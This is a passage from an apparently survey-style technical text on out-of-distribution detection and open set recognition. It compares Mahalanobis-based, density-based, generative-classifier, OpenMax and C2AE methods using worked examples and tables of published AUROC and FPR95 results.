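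Labels therefore matter much more for near-OOD images than the SVHN experiments suggest. Even the class-blind Gaussian depends on labels indirectly, since the network learned its features by classifying.

### Subtracting a class-blind distance

An AUROC of 74.9% is still poor, and lower than MSP's 80.1% on the same task. Ren and colleagues examined the distance direction by direction and found that CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the CIFAR-100 classes only in the 120 directions of largest variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to the distance for images from both datasets, and random variation in those amounts obscured the difference.

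This seems to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found that low-variance directions contributed most to detection. The results differ because of the foreign images used. House numbers have unusual values even in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Photographs from CIFAR-10 resemble those from CIFAR-100 in most respects, so a detector has to rely on the directions that distinguish objects.

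Ren and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to all the features as well as one to each class, and subtract its distance d₀:

relative distance = minₖ dₖ(z) − d₀(z).

A feature with nearly the same distribution in every class adds nearly the same amount to both distances, so its effect nearly cancels in the relative distance. They demonstrated this with 1,024 simulated features. Two normal classes differed only in the first feature, where they had means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, while foreign inputs had means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features were noise. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 83.1%, and the relative distance separated normal from foreign inputs perfectly.

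In the two-dimensional example, the relative distance is 16 at (0, 0) and −0.94 at (4, 0), so the point between the classes stands out. But the distance is also −0.94 at (4, 4), because the deviation in the second feature cancels. Removing irrelevant noise this way also discards the evidence that made SVHN easy to detect, so the method suits near OOD inputs better than inputs that are strange in ways unrelated to the classes.

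The relative distance is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and a background distribution, which replaces the unknown p_O in the optimal refusal rule. The background must not fit the normal data too well. If it were exactly p(z), the ratio p(z|y)/p(z) would equal the posterior divided by the class frequency, and for equally common classes the score would rank inputs exactly as the largest posterior does. The method can detect novelty because the background is a single Gaussian, which spreads probability into regions that the real classes leave empty.

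An experiment by Ren and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which can represent more complicated densities. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the plain score improved from 74.9% to 76.1%, but the relative score fell from 81.0% to 78.3%.

The table gives some of their other AUROC results, in percent. The genomic data are DNA sequences from known and unknown classes of bacteria, and CLINC contains user requests with known and unknown purposes. ViT is a Vision Transformer and BERT is a language model. "Pre-trained" means that the researchers used the features without further training on the normal classes, so there is no MSP result.

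| Network | Normal and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Genomic | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT, pre-trained | CLINC | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| ViT, pre-trained | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Subtracting the background improved detection a lot with pre-trained features but made it slightly worse after fine-tuning on these two tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with class labels removes most of the features that carry no class information, so the subtraction has little left to cancel.

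Genomic data were an exception, with a large gain even after fine-tuning. The ordinary distance was also unstable on these data. As the network trained from scratch, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% but the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, so a better classifier does not necessarily have features that suit the ordinary distance. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

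### Novelty from density, ambiguity from entropy

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* separates two questions that a single score can confuse: whether an input is unfamiliar, and whether it is ambiguous. After training a classifier, its method (DDU) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, this time with a separate covariance for each. It then adds the joint densities over the classes to get

p(z) = Σₖ p(z|k) p(y = k).

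If this density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the prediction is unreliable. If it is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities indicates whether the input is ambiguous between classes. The novelty score does not depend on any particular label.

A separate softmax is useful even though the fitted Gaussians also imply a posterior, because one Gaussian per class generally cannot maximise both log p(y|z), which gives the best posterior, and log p(z), which gives the best density. In a synthetic example with three classes and 4% wrong labels, the Gaussians' posterior put high probability on one class at a point that was ambiguous because of the label noise.

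No density model in feature space can detect an anomaly that the network maps to the same features as normal inputs. This problem is called feature collapse. For example, a network trained to tell bananas from tomatoes may measure only colour, so it gives a lemon the same features as a banana. Classification training does not penalise the network for discarding the difference between the two.

To discourage collapse, DDU tries to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

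K_L · distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(z, z′) ≤ K_U · distance(x, x′).

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, while the upper limit prevents tiny changes in an input from causing large changes in its features. DDU uses residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x), and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences. If g multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most c, where c is below 1, their distance after the residual connection is at least 1 − c times their original distance. This encourages the lower limit but cannot guarantee it for a whole network, because images have far more dimensions than features and some different images must therefore end up close together.

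In the Dirty-MNIST test, the feature densities of digits and clothing pictures did not overlap with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18, but they did with LeNet and VGG-16, which lack these constraints.

The next table gives AUROC values for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks and uses the entropy of the result.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
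|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Energy score | 94.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| DDU density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble with one network instead of five, and it classified as accurately as an ordinary network. It did less well when it was trained on ImageNet and had to detect images from ImageNet-O, a difficult set whose classes are not in the training data. The AUROC was 59.4% for a ResNet-50 and 63.2% for a wider ResNet. For VGG-16 it was 51.7%, little better than guessing.

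These comparisons do not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation, because VGG-16 also lacks residual connections. The researchers acknowledge that residual connections alone may provide some of the benefit.

Separating novelty from ambiguity also helped in choosing which images to label. In one experiment, a network started with 20 labelled digits, and each round added labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty. The pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by feature density gave 70% test accuracy with 240 labelled images. Choosing by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits from which the network learned little.

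*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) extended DDU to classifying individual pixels in Pascal VOC photographs. It reports that density again captured unfamiliarity and entropy captured ambiguity, but its evidence for this is a visual comparison of four images.

Other training methods may make collapse worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls the features of each class towards their mean, harms OOD detection.

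### Normalising the length of the features

The Mahalanobis detector's results vary greatly between networks, even between good classifiers. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared two networks trained on ImageNet. A SwinV2 transformer classified 87.1% of images correctly, but the detector's FPR95 was 58.2% on NINCO, an OOD dataset cleaned of images that show ImageNet classes. A Vision Transformer trained with the augreg recipe was less accurate, at 84.5%, but the detector's FPR95 was 31.3%.

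They traced the difference to the Gaussian assumption. In high-dimensional space, samples from one Gaussian have nearly the same length. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent N(0,1) numbers has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lengths of SwinV2's features varied far more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes, while those of the augreg network's features were roughly as expected.

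The shared covariance also fitted SwinV2 badly. On a measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared one, SwinV2 scored 0.26 and the augreg network scored 0.05.

These variations affected detection because the distance depended strongly on feature length. On SwinV2, images with short features received small distances whether or not they were OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images. Artificially lengthening the features of OOD images made them easier to detect. The dependence on length also explains failures on blank or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short features.

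As a remedy, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and do the same with test images. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Like any non-linear change of coordinates, this alters what counts as unusual, and it also discards length. For SwinV2, the division reduced the mismatch in variance from 0.26 to 0.12.

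They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent.

| Network | Energy score | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 35.5 | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| DeiT3-B | 54.7 | 39.8 | 32.5 | 37.9 | 32.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 27.2 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 33.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
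| Mean of 44 networks | 53.0 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

Normalisation improved detection with the ordinary distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were augreg networks, whose feature lengths already fitted the Gaussian assumption. Before normalisation, the relative distance was slightly better on average than the ordinary one, but afterwards the ordinary distance was better by four points.

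Normalisation also helped beyond ImageNet, reducing the average FPR95 across eight networks trained on CIFAR-100 from 52.5% to 44.1%. It also fixed the failures on simple synthetic images. SwinV2 had an FPR95 above 10% on 10 of 17 such test sets before normalisation and on none afterwards.

Near OOD images remain difficult. On SSB-hard, normalisation lowered the FPR95 of SwinV2 from 81.4% to 62.0%, but the energy score did better, at 47.8%. The ranking reversed on the much easier iNaturalist, where the normalised distance had an FPR95 of 1.6% and the energy score 13.9%, so an average over both kinds of data does not show which method is better on each.

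*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead of the feature lengths. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8% in the paper's near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18. It also improved the relative distance, so the two corrections are not interchangeable.

*MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of an input's distances to the classes. A normal input should be close to one class and far from the others, while a foreign input may be moderately far from all of them. In the two-dimensional example, the squared distances to the two classes are 0 and 64 at (4, 0), but 16 and 16 at (0, 0). Low variance therefore identifies the point between the classes.

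However, this variance cannot measure rarity by itself. The term zᵀS⁻¹z appears in every distance, so it cancels from their differences, as it does from the posterior. At (4, 4) the distances are 16 and 80, which differ by 64, as they do at the centre of the class. At (40, 0) they are 1,296 and 1,936, so the variance is 100 times larger and the outlier looks more normal than any real member of a class. To reject such inputs, a detector still needs the distance to the nearest class.

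Detection can depend heavily on the type of change, as results outside photography show. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) altered recordings of brain activity to imitate differences in equipment and processing. The Mahalanobis distance detected resampled signals, shuffled channels and changed reference electrodes better than scores based on the network's predictions did. When a high-pass filter removed the slow part of the signal, the distance performed worse than chance, ranking altered recordings as more normal than the originals. This may be because filtering weakens the network's activations, as blank images do, which brings the features closer to the class means.

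## Generative models of inputs and labels

A class-conditional generative model learns p(x|y) for the whole input, such as every pixel of an image, whereas a density over a classifier's features cannot recover information the classifier has discarded.

### Classifying by Bayes' rule

Such a model classifies an input by asking which class makes it most probable, after allowing for how common the classes are:

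p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x|k) p(k).

The posterior p(y|x) is the joint density p(x,y) divided by the input marginal p(x), so one model supplies all three. Such a model is a generative classifier, whereas a discriminative classifier learns only p(y|x).

### Normalising flows

This approach needs a density that a computer can evaluate for images. A normalising flow provides one through an invertible network f, which turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. The model assumes that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The rule for changing coordinates then gives

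log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches space around x. Training adjusts f to maximize log p(x) on the training images.

Glow, a widely used flow, consists mainly of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two halves and leaves one unchanged. It scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a small network computes from the unchanged half. This step is easy to reverse, and its volume term is just the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

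To include class labels, one can give each class its own Gaussian distribution over z. The volume term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the class posterior. The result resembles the Gaussian detector in feature space, except that f is invertible, so it cannot map two different images to the same z.

### Adding a classifier to a flow

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, used the other factorisation, p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x). A flow estimates p(x), and a linear classifier applied to z estimates p(y|x). Training maximises

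log p(y|x) + λ log p(x).

With λ = 1 this is the exact joint log-likelihood, but p(x) then dominates because an image has thousands of dimensions and a label has one. The researchers therefore set λ close to 1/D, where D is the number of input dimensions. They also prefer a small λ because the volume term rewards the network for reacting strongly to small changes in the image, whereas classifiers usually benefit from reacting weakly to them.

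The table shows the effect of λ for a model trained on SVHN house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Bits per dimension is an image's surprise in bits divided by D, so a lower value means a more probable image.

| λ | Classification error, SVHN | Bits per dimension, SVHN | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 |
| 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 |
| 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 6.16 |
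| 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 |

With λ = 0, the network never learns a density, and the two datasets look equally improbable. Larger values of λ give a better density of house numbers but a worse classifier. The proposed rule refuses an input if its p(x) is below a threshold set slightly under the lowest p(x) in the training set. This rule uses only the marginal, so the labels affect it only through their influence on f.

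### How little the label weighs

Fetaya and colleagues studied why generative classifiers need such weights. They trained a version of Glow with one Gaussian per class on CIFAR-10, and their most accurate model used 3.53 bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the total surprise per image is about 10,800 bits, or 7,500 nats.

A model that ignores ten equally common classes loses only 2.3 nats, or 0.001 bits per dimension, which is too little to show up in results rounded to two decimals. A lead of about 14 nats makes the correct class almost certain, but even that is less than 0.2% of the image's negative log-likelihood.

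The next table shows how this imbalance affects training on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ is an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The "separate dimensions" model stores class information in a few dimensions of z and gives extra weight to the classification loss for those dimensions.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
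| Flow | Extra weight on the label | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Flow | Separate dimensions for the label | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | Extra weight on the label | 85.8% | 3.34 |

Raising the flow's accuracy from 56.8% to 84.0% cost 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 130 nats per image. For PixelCNN++ the cost was about 620 nats. Likelihood alone therefore favours the worse classifier in both cases. (The flows also modelled some added noise channels, so their bits per dimension are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.)

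Extra weight on the label improved the classification, but wrongly labelled images still did not stand out under the joint density, as described earlier.

Fetaya and colleagues also tested blends of two images from different classes, which correspond to the point between two classes in the feature-space example. On MNIST, the density fell sharply between the two digits, and every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more probable on average than real photographs. The detector accepted every blend from 1,179 pairs, although the same threshold rejected 21% of real test images.

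To find the cause, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The model classified 98% of these digits correctly, but it now accepted blends as readily as the CIFAR-10 model did. So the failure can arise even when classification is easy, if most of the variation between images has nothing to do with the class.

### Foreign images with a higher density

Generative models can also fail without any mismatch between input and label. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but 2.39 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The model therefore gave the average SVHN image a log density about 2,300 nats higher than the average CIFAR-10 test image.

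The same thing happened with a model trained on the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, which used 2.96 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.83 on MNIST digits. Autoregressive models and variational autoencoders had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows did not help.

Class labels cannot correct an error of this size if the label comes from the model. With ten classes, the joint log density at the best label is at most 2.3 nats below the marginal log density, and the house numbers had an advantage about 1,000 times larger than that.

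The problem depends on which dataset is the normal one. A flow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density. The hybrid model's successful test in the earlier table also used SVHN as the normal dataset, so it was the easier case. When other researchers later trained that kind of hybrid on CIFAR-10, it gave higher densities to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which was much higher for house numbers, but flows with a constant volume term also failed. They then approximated log p(x) by a quadratic function around the mean image. If both datasets have the same mean, and one ignores interactions between dimensions, the difference in average log density is

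average over foreign data − average over normal data ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ),

where vᵢ and uᵢ are the variances of foreign and normal data in dimension i, and hᵢ is the curvature of log p(x). The curvature is negative near a peak, so a foreign dataset with smaller variances gets a higher density. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. In line with this explanation, making images greyer raised their likelihood.

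A perfect density model can fail in the same way. Suppose normal inputs consist of 3,072 independent numbers with distribution N(0,1), and foreign inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.8. The average log density of the foreign inputs is then 307 nats higher, while the log density of normal inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. Scoring by density would rank almost every foreign input as more normal than almost every normal one.

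But the foreign inputs in this example are easy to find, because their densities are too high. Normal inputs almost never come near the peak of the density, since that would require nearly all 3,072 numbers to be small at once. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose log density is unusually high or unusually low. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that tests batches of inputs and solves many of the known failures.

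They mention two other explanations. Density may mostly reflect the background of an image, which fills more pixels than the object, or a single Gaussian for z may be a poor fit for data with many clusters. Using one Gaussian per class may not solve the second problem, since the model that accepted all the CIFAR-10 blends already did this.

The problem may be largely specific to images. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes it as rare in tables of measurements.

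### Comparing the density with a reference

Several methods keep the generative model but correct its density. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios and corrections for input complexity among them. A likelihood ratio divides p(x) by a background model's density, so features common to both, such as a smooth sky, cancel, much as in the relative Mahalanobis distance. A complexity correction adjusts for how well a general-purpose compressor compresses the image. Almost any compressor would give simple images such as house numbers short codes, so a short code from the trained model is weak evidence that they belong to its training data.

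Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changes the input instead. The method compares each image with a memory bank of in-distribution examples and distorts it more if it is less similar to them. This lowers the likelihood of foreign images relative to normal ones, so that normal images have the higher likelihood, as expected. The order stayed correct even when the flow received only noise in place of the image. In that test, the comparison with the memory bank must have done the detection, since the flow had no access to the image.

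### Modelling features instead of pixels

Zhang and colleagues suspected that flows have difficulty representing raw images. In their model, OpenHybrid, an encoder turns the image into 512 features and passes them to both an ordinary classifier and a flow. The three parts train together. The model rejects an image if the flow assigns its features a low density, and otherwise outputs the classifier's prediction.

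The table gives AUROC values in percent for open set recognition. The first three datasets each have six known and four unknown classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 20 known and 180 unknown classes.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Classifier on a flow of pixels | 64.3 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| OpenHybrid | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 79.3 |

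The pixel-based hybrid did worse than a plain softmax on every dataset, although these figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own version of it. OpenHybrid also reached an AUROC of 99.8% on the notorious case of CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Training all the parts together gave an F-score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.865 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.791 when the encoder and classifier were fixed before the flow was trained.

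OpenHybrid models the density of an encoder's features, not of the image. The encoder is not invertible, so the change-of-variables formula has no volume term for it. If the encoder halved all 512 features and the flow adapted, the log density would rise by 512 × log 2, about 355 nats, without any improvement in the model. The classification loss discourages the encoder from mapping all images to a single point, but does not force it to preserve what distinguishes an unknown class. Zhang and colleagues think the features suit the flow's single Gaussian better than pixels do, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

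More recent work supports modelling features instead of images. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the density of features from pre-trained encoders, and found that likelihood performed as well as the best existing detectors. They attribute the earlier failures of likelihood to properties of the image space rather than to likelihood itself.

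Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal score if OOD data are uniform in the chosen coordinates, the assumption discussed earlier. Here the coordinates are the features.

If foreign inputs are not uniformly distributed, a more accurate density model of the normal data can be worse at detecting them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example where normal data follow N(0,1) and foreign data follow N(2,1). Scoring by the true normal density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it penalises inputs below zero that are almost certainly normal. A Gaussian with its mean far below zero fits the normal data poorly, but it ranks larger inputs as more anomalous and so reaches nearly 92.1%, the best possible value.

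The paper reports a similar effect with one Gaussian per class in feature space. Gradually replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix worsened the model's fit to the normal data but improved detection at every step.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also serve as generative classifiers. During training, the network receives a noisy image and its class, and predicts the noise. With suitable weights, the average squared error of these predictions gives a bound on log p(x|y). To classify an image, one adds noise to it, predicts that noise for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error.

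*BiGain* (2026) uses the same noise samples for every class:

error(x, y) = (1/S) Σₛ ‖εₛ − ε̂(xₛ, y, tₛ)‖².

Here S is the number of samples, εₛ is the noise, xₛ is the noisy image at noise level tₛ, and ε̂ is the network's prediction. Some images and noise samples are harder than others whatever the class, and this shared difficulty largely cancels when one compares classes. The label's effect on the error can therefore decide the classification even if it is tiny compared with the total error. But only the total error can indicate that the image is foreign.

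The main practical problem is the amount of computation required. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) uses 50 noise levels per class, so classifying one image among 1,000 classes would take 50,000 network evaluations. BiGain reduces this number by eliminating unlikely classes in rounds. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) still calls the computation required "impractically high", especially for diffusion models.

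That paper reports that generative classifiers have advantages on realistic benchmarks, both on familiar data and under distribution shift. The distribution-shift tests use known classes in unfamiliar conditions, so they measure classification accuracy rather than detection of foreign inputs.

Other results on robustness are mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) added increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style to images. The accuracy of a diffusion classifier fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for a supervised Vision Transformer and 5 for one with self-supervised pre-training. Because of the computation required, this comparison covered only about 12,000 images. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) found its diffusion classifier much more accurate than discriminative ones on adversarial images, but less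 accurate on images with almost no corruption.

It is also unclear whether the benefits come from modelling p(x|y). *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) compared three kinds of generative classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same classes, a diffusion classifier beat all but one of the discriminative networks. An autoregressive classifier had no such advantage, and neither did IBINN, a flow whose information-bottleneck objective favours information about the class over other details of the image. The paper therefore attributes the diffusion model's success on sketches to its being trained to remove noise.

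Sudakov et al. (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, had better results with an autoregressive model that can predict the parts of an image in any order. On faces from CelebA, a standard discriminative network was more accurate on familiar data but did poorly when the data shifted. The autoregressive model usually had the highest accuracy when each classifier was judged on the group of images it handled worst. It also outperformed a diffusion classifier overall, although the latter was slightly more accurate on familiar satellite images.

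The prediction or reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) applies this to copy detection patterns, printed codes that help identify counterfeit goods. The network is trained only on authentic prints. It receives the printed code and a text prompt that names the printer, so the printer acts as the class label. A large error suggests a forgery.

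But diffusion models can also reconstruct out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) note that the reconstruction error may be as low for OOD inputs as for normal ones, or lower. They add a second score, which measures how sensitive the network's internal features are during denoising, and report an average AUROC about six points above the strongest competing methods. Their detector uses no class labels.

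## A separate acceptance region for each class

A classifier assigns every possible input to one of its classes, so at least one class must cover an infinite region. In the example of two equally likely classes, N(0,1) and N(4,1), the boundary lies at x = 2 and class 2 covers everything above it, including x = 10 and x = 1,000. Open set recognition needs bounded regions, and one way to get them is to accept a label only where inputs of that class occur.

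### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) described this problem for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a plane. A machine trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs labels everything on the dogs' side of the plane "dog", even a raccoon far from any training example. Training places the plane as far as possible from the examples on both sides, but it doesn't limit how far the "dog" region extends away from the plane.

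Scheirer and colleagues use the term open space for the part of the input space that is far from the training data. They define the open space risk of a class as

(volume of the class's region that lies in open space) / (volume of the class's whole region).

Measuring both volumes inside a large ball that contains the training data keeps them finite. Suppose inputs range from −20 to 20, and open space for class 2 is everything more than 3 from the class mean. The classifier's region for class 2 runs from 2 to 20, and the part from 7 to 20 is open space, so the risk is 13/18, or 0.72. Wider limits bring the risk closer to 1. Accepting the label only between 2 and 7 reduces it to zero.

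An empty region would also have no open space risk, so the learner minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data. The 1-vs-set machine, introduced in the same paper, adds a second plane and accepts only inputs between the two. This removes much of the open space, although the slab between the planes is still infinite.

Like plain density scoring, this measure depends on the coordinates and assumes uniformly distributed outliers. Scheirer and colleagues justify the assumption with the principle of indifference, which gives all alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one.

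They also propose a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are those that the system must recognise. If it learns six of ten digits and has to recognise those six among all ten, the openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13%.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax of a trained classifier and measures distance between vectors of logits. These vectors contain more than the score of the best class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for instance, also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish. OpenMax works as follows:

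1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance of each of these images from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests this type of distribution.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the largest logits. For each class k, read Fₖ from the fitted distribution. It rises from 0 to 1 as the image's distance from the class mean passes the largest distances seen in training.
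4. Reduce each of these logits from ℓₖ to ℓₖ(1 − wₖFₖ). The weight wₖ falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth.
5. Add up the amounts removed and use the sum as the logit of an extra class, "unknown". Then apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits.
6. Reject the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose there are three classes, with logits of 10, 4 and 1 and weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.997. If the image is far from every class mean, with Fₖ = 0.9 for every class, the logits become 4, 2.8 and 1. The amounts removed, 6 and 1.2, are added to give "unknown" a logit of 7.2. Its probability is then 0.95, so OpenMax rejects the image.

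The free shift in the logits described earlier can change which images OpenMax rejects. If the network subtracted 10 from every logit of every image, its predictions and the Euclidean distances between logit vectors would stay the same. But the three logits would be 0, −6 and −9, the "unknown" logit would be −1.8, and the "unknown" class would have a probability of only 0.14.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They used 80,000 test images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but are confidently assigned to a class by a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. OpenMax had an F-score of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine that used the same logits.

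OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, because the procedure that creates them raises one logit without reproducing the usual pattern in the others. It was weaker on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, because an unfamiliar species of shark produces nearly the same pattern as a familiar one. Bendale and Boult prove that their method limits open space risk, but only in the space of logits, so a foreign image can still go undetected because of feature collapse.

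Later methods changed what OpenMax measures. CROSR trains a network to classify and reconstruct images, then measures distances using both the logits and the features needed for reconstruction. These features can retain details that the logits omit. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) models the activations directly, without class means or distances, and reports better results than OpenMax.

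### Rebuilding an input under each label

In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel (2019) test each label by trying to reconstruct the image with it. They first train an encoder and a classifier in the usual way. Then they hold both fixed and train a decoder that receives the image's features and a candidate label. The label scales and shifts the features to change the decoder's output.

The decoder has to reproduce the image when the label is correct. When the label is wrong, its training target is an image from another class, so it learns to reconstruct the original badly. This imitates the case of an unknown image, for which every available label is wrong.

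At test time, the decoder reconstructs the image with each of the K labels. If the smallest reconstruction error is below a threshold, the system accepts the image and outputs the classifier's prediction. That prediction may differ from the label that gave the smallest error, so the system can accept an image because it reconstructs well with the label "cat" and then classify it as a dog. Trying every label also makes the method slow when there are many classes.

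The table gives AUROC values in percent for separating known from unknown classes. The CIFAR+50 test uses four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown. The other columns use the same kinds of split as the open set tests in the previous section.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
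| OpenMax | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 79.6 | 57.6 |
| C2AE | 98.9 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 | 74.8 |

OpenMax was hardly better than the plain softmax here, and slightly worse on two datasets. C2AE scored much higher than both methods on photographs of objects. OpenHybrid, described in the previous section, later scored higher still on all four datasets it shares with this table.

Oza and Patel also tested which parts of the method mattered, using photographs of 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones. A decoder trained only to reconstruct images did better than a softmax threshold, but its F-score fell quickly as openness increased. Adding labels and training with wrong ones made the score much more stable. The same change also replaced a rough rule for setting the threshold with one based on the errors under right and wrong labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.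 Fitting the tails of these errors with extreme value theory improved the results further.

In *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, Sun and colleagues (2020) train an autoencoder whose encoder turns an image into a latent vector z, with a separate Gaussian distribution of z for each class. An image counts as unknown if z is improbable under every class or if the decoder reconstructs the image badly. The second test can catch an image from an unknown class that the encoder has placed close to a known class, if the decoder then produces a typical member of the known class instead of the original image. *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020) extends this approach.

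### One threshold or many

C2AE, like most OOD detectors, applies the same threshold to every class. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that this makes the false alarm rate differ between classes. The largest logit tends to be higher for some classes than for others, so a threshold that accepts 95% of all normal images may reject far more than 5% of the images in one class.

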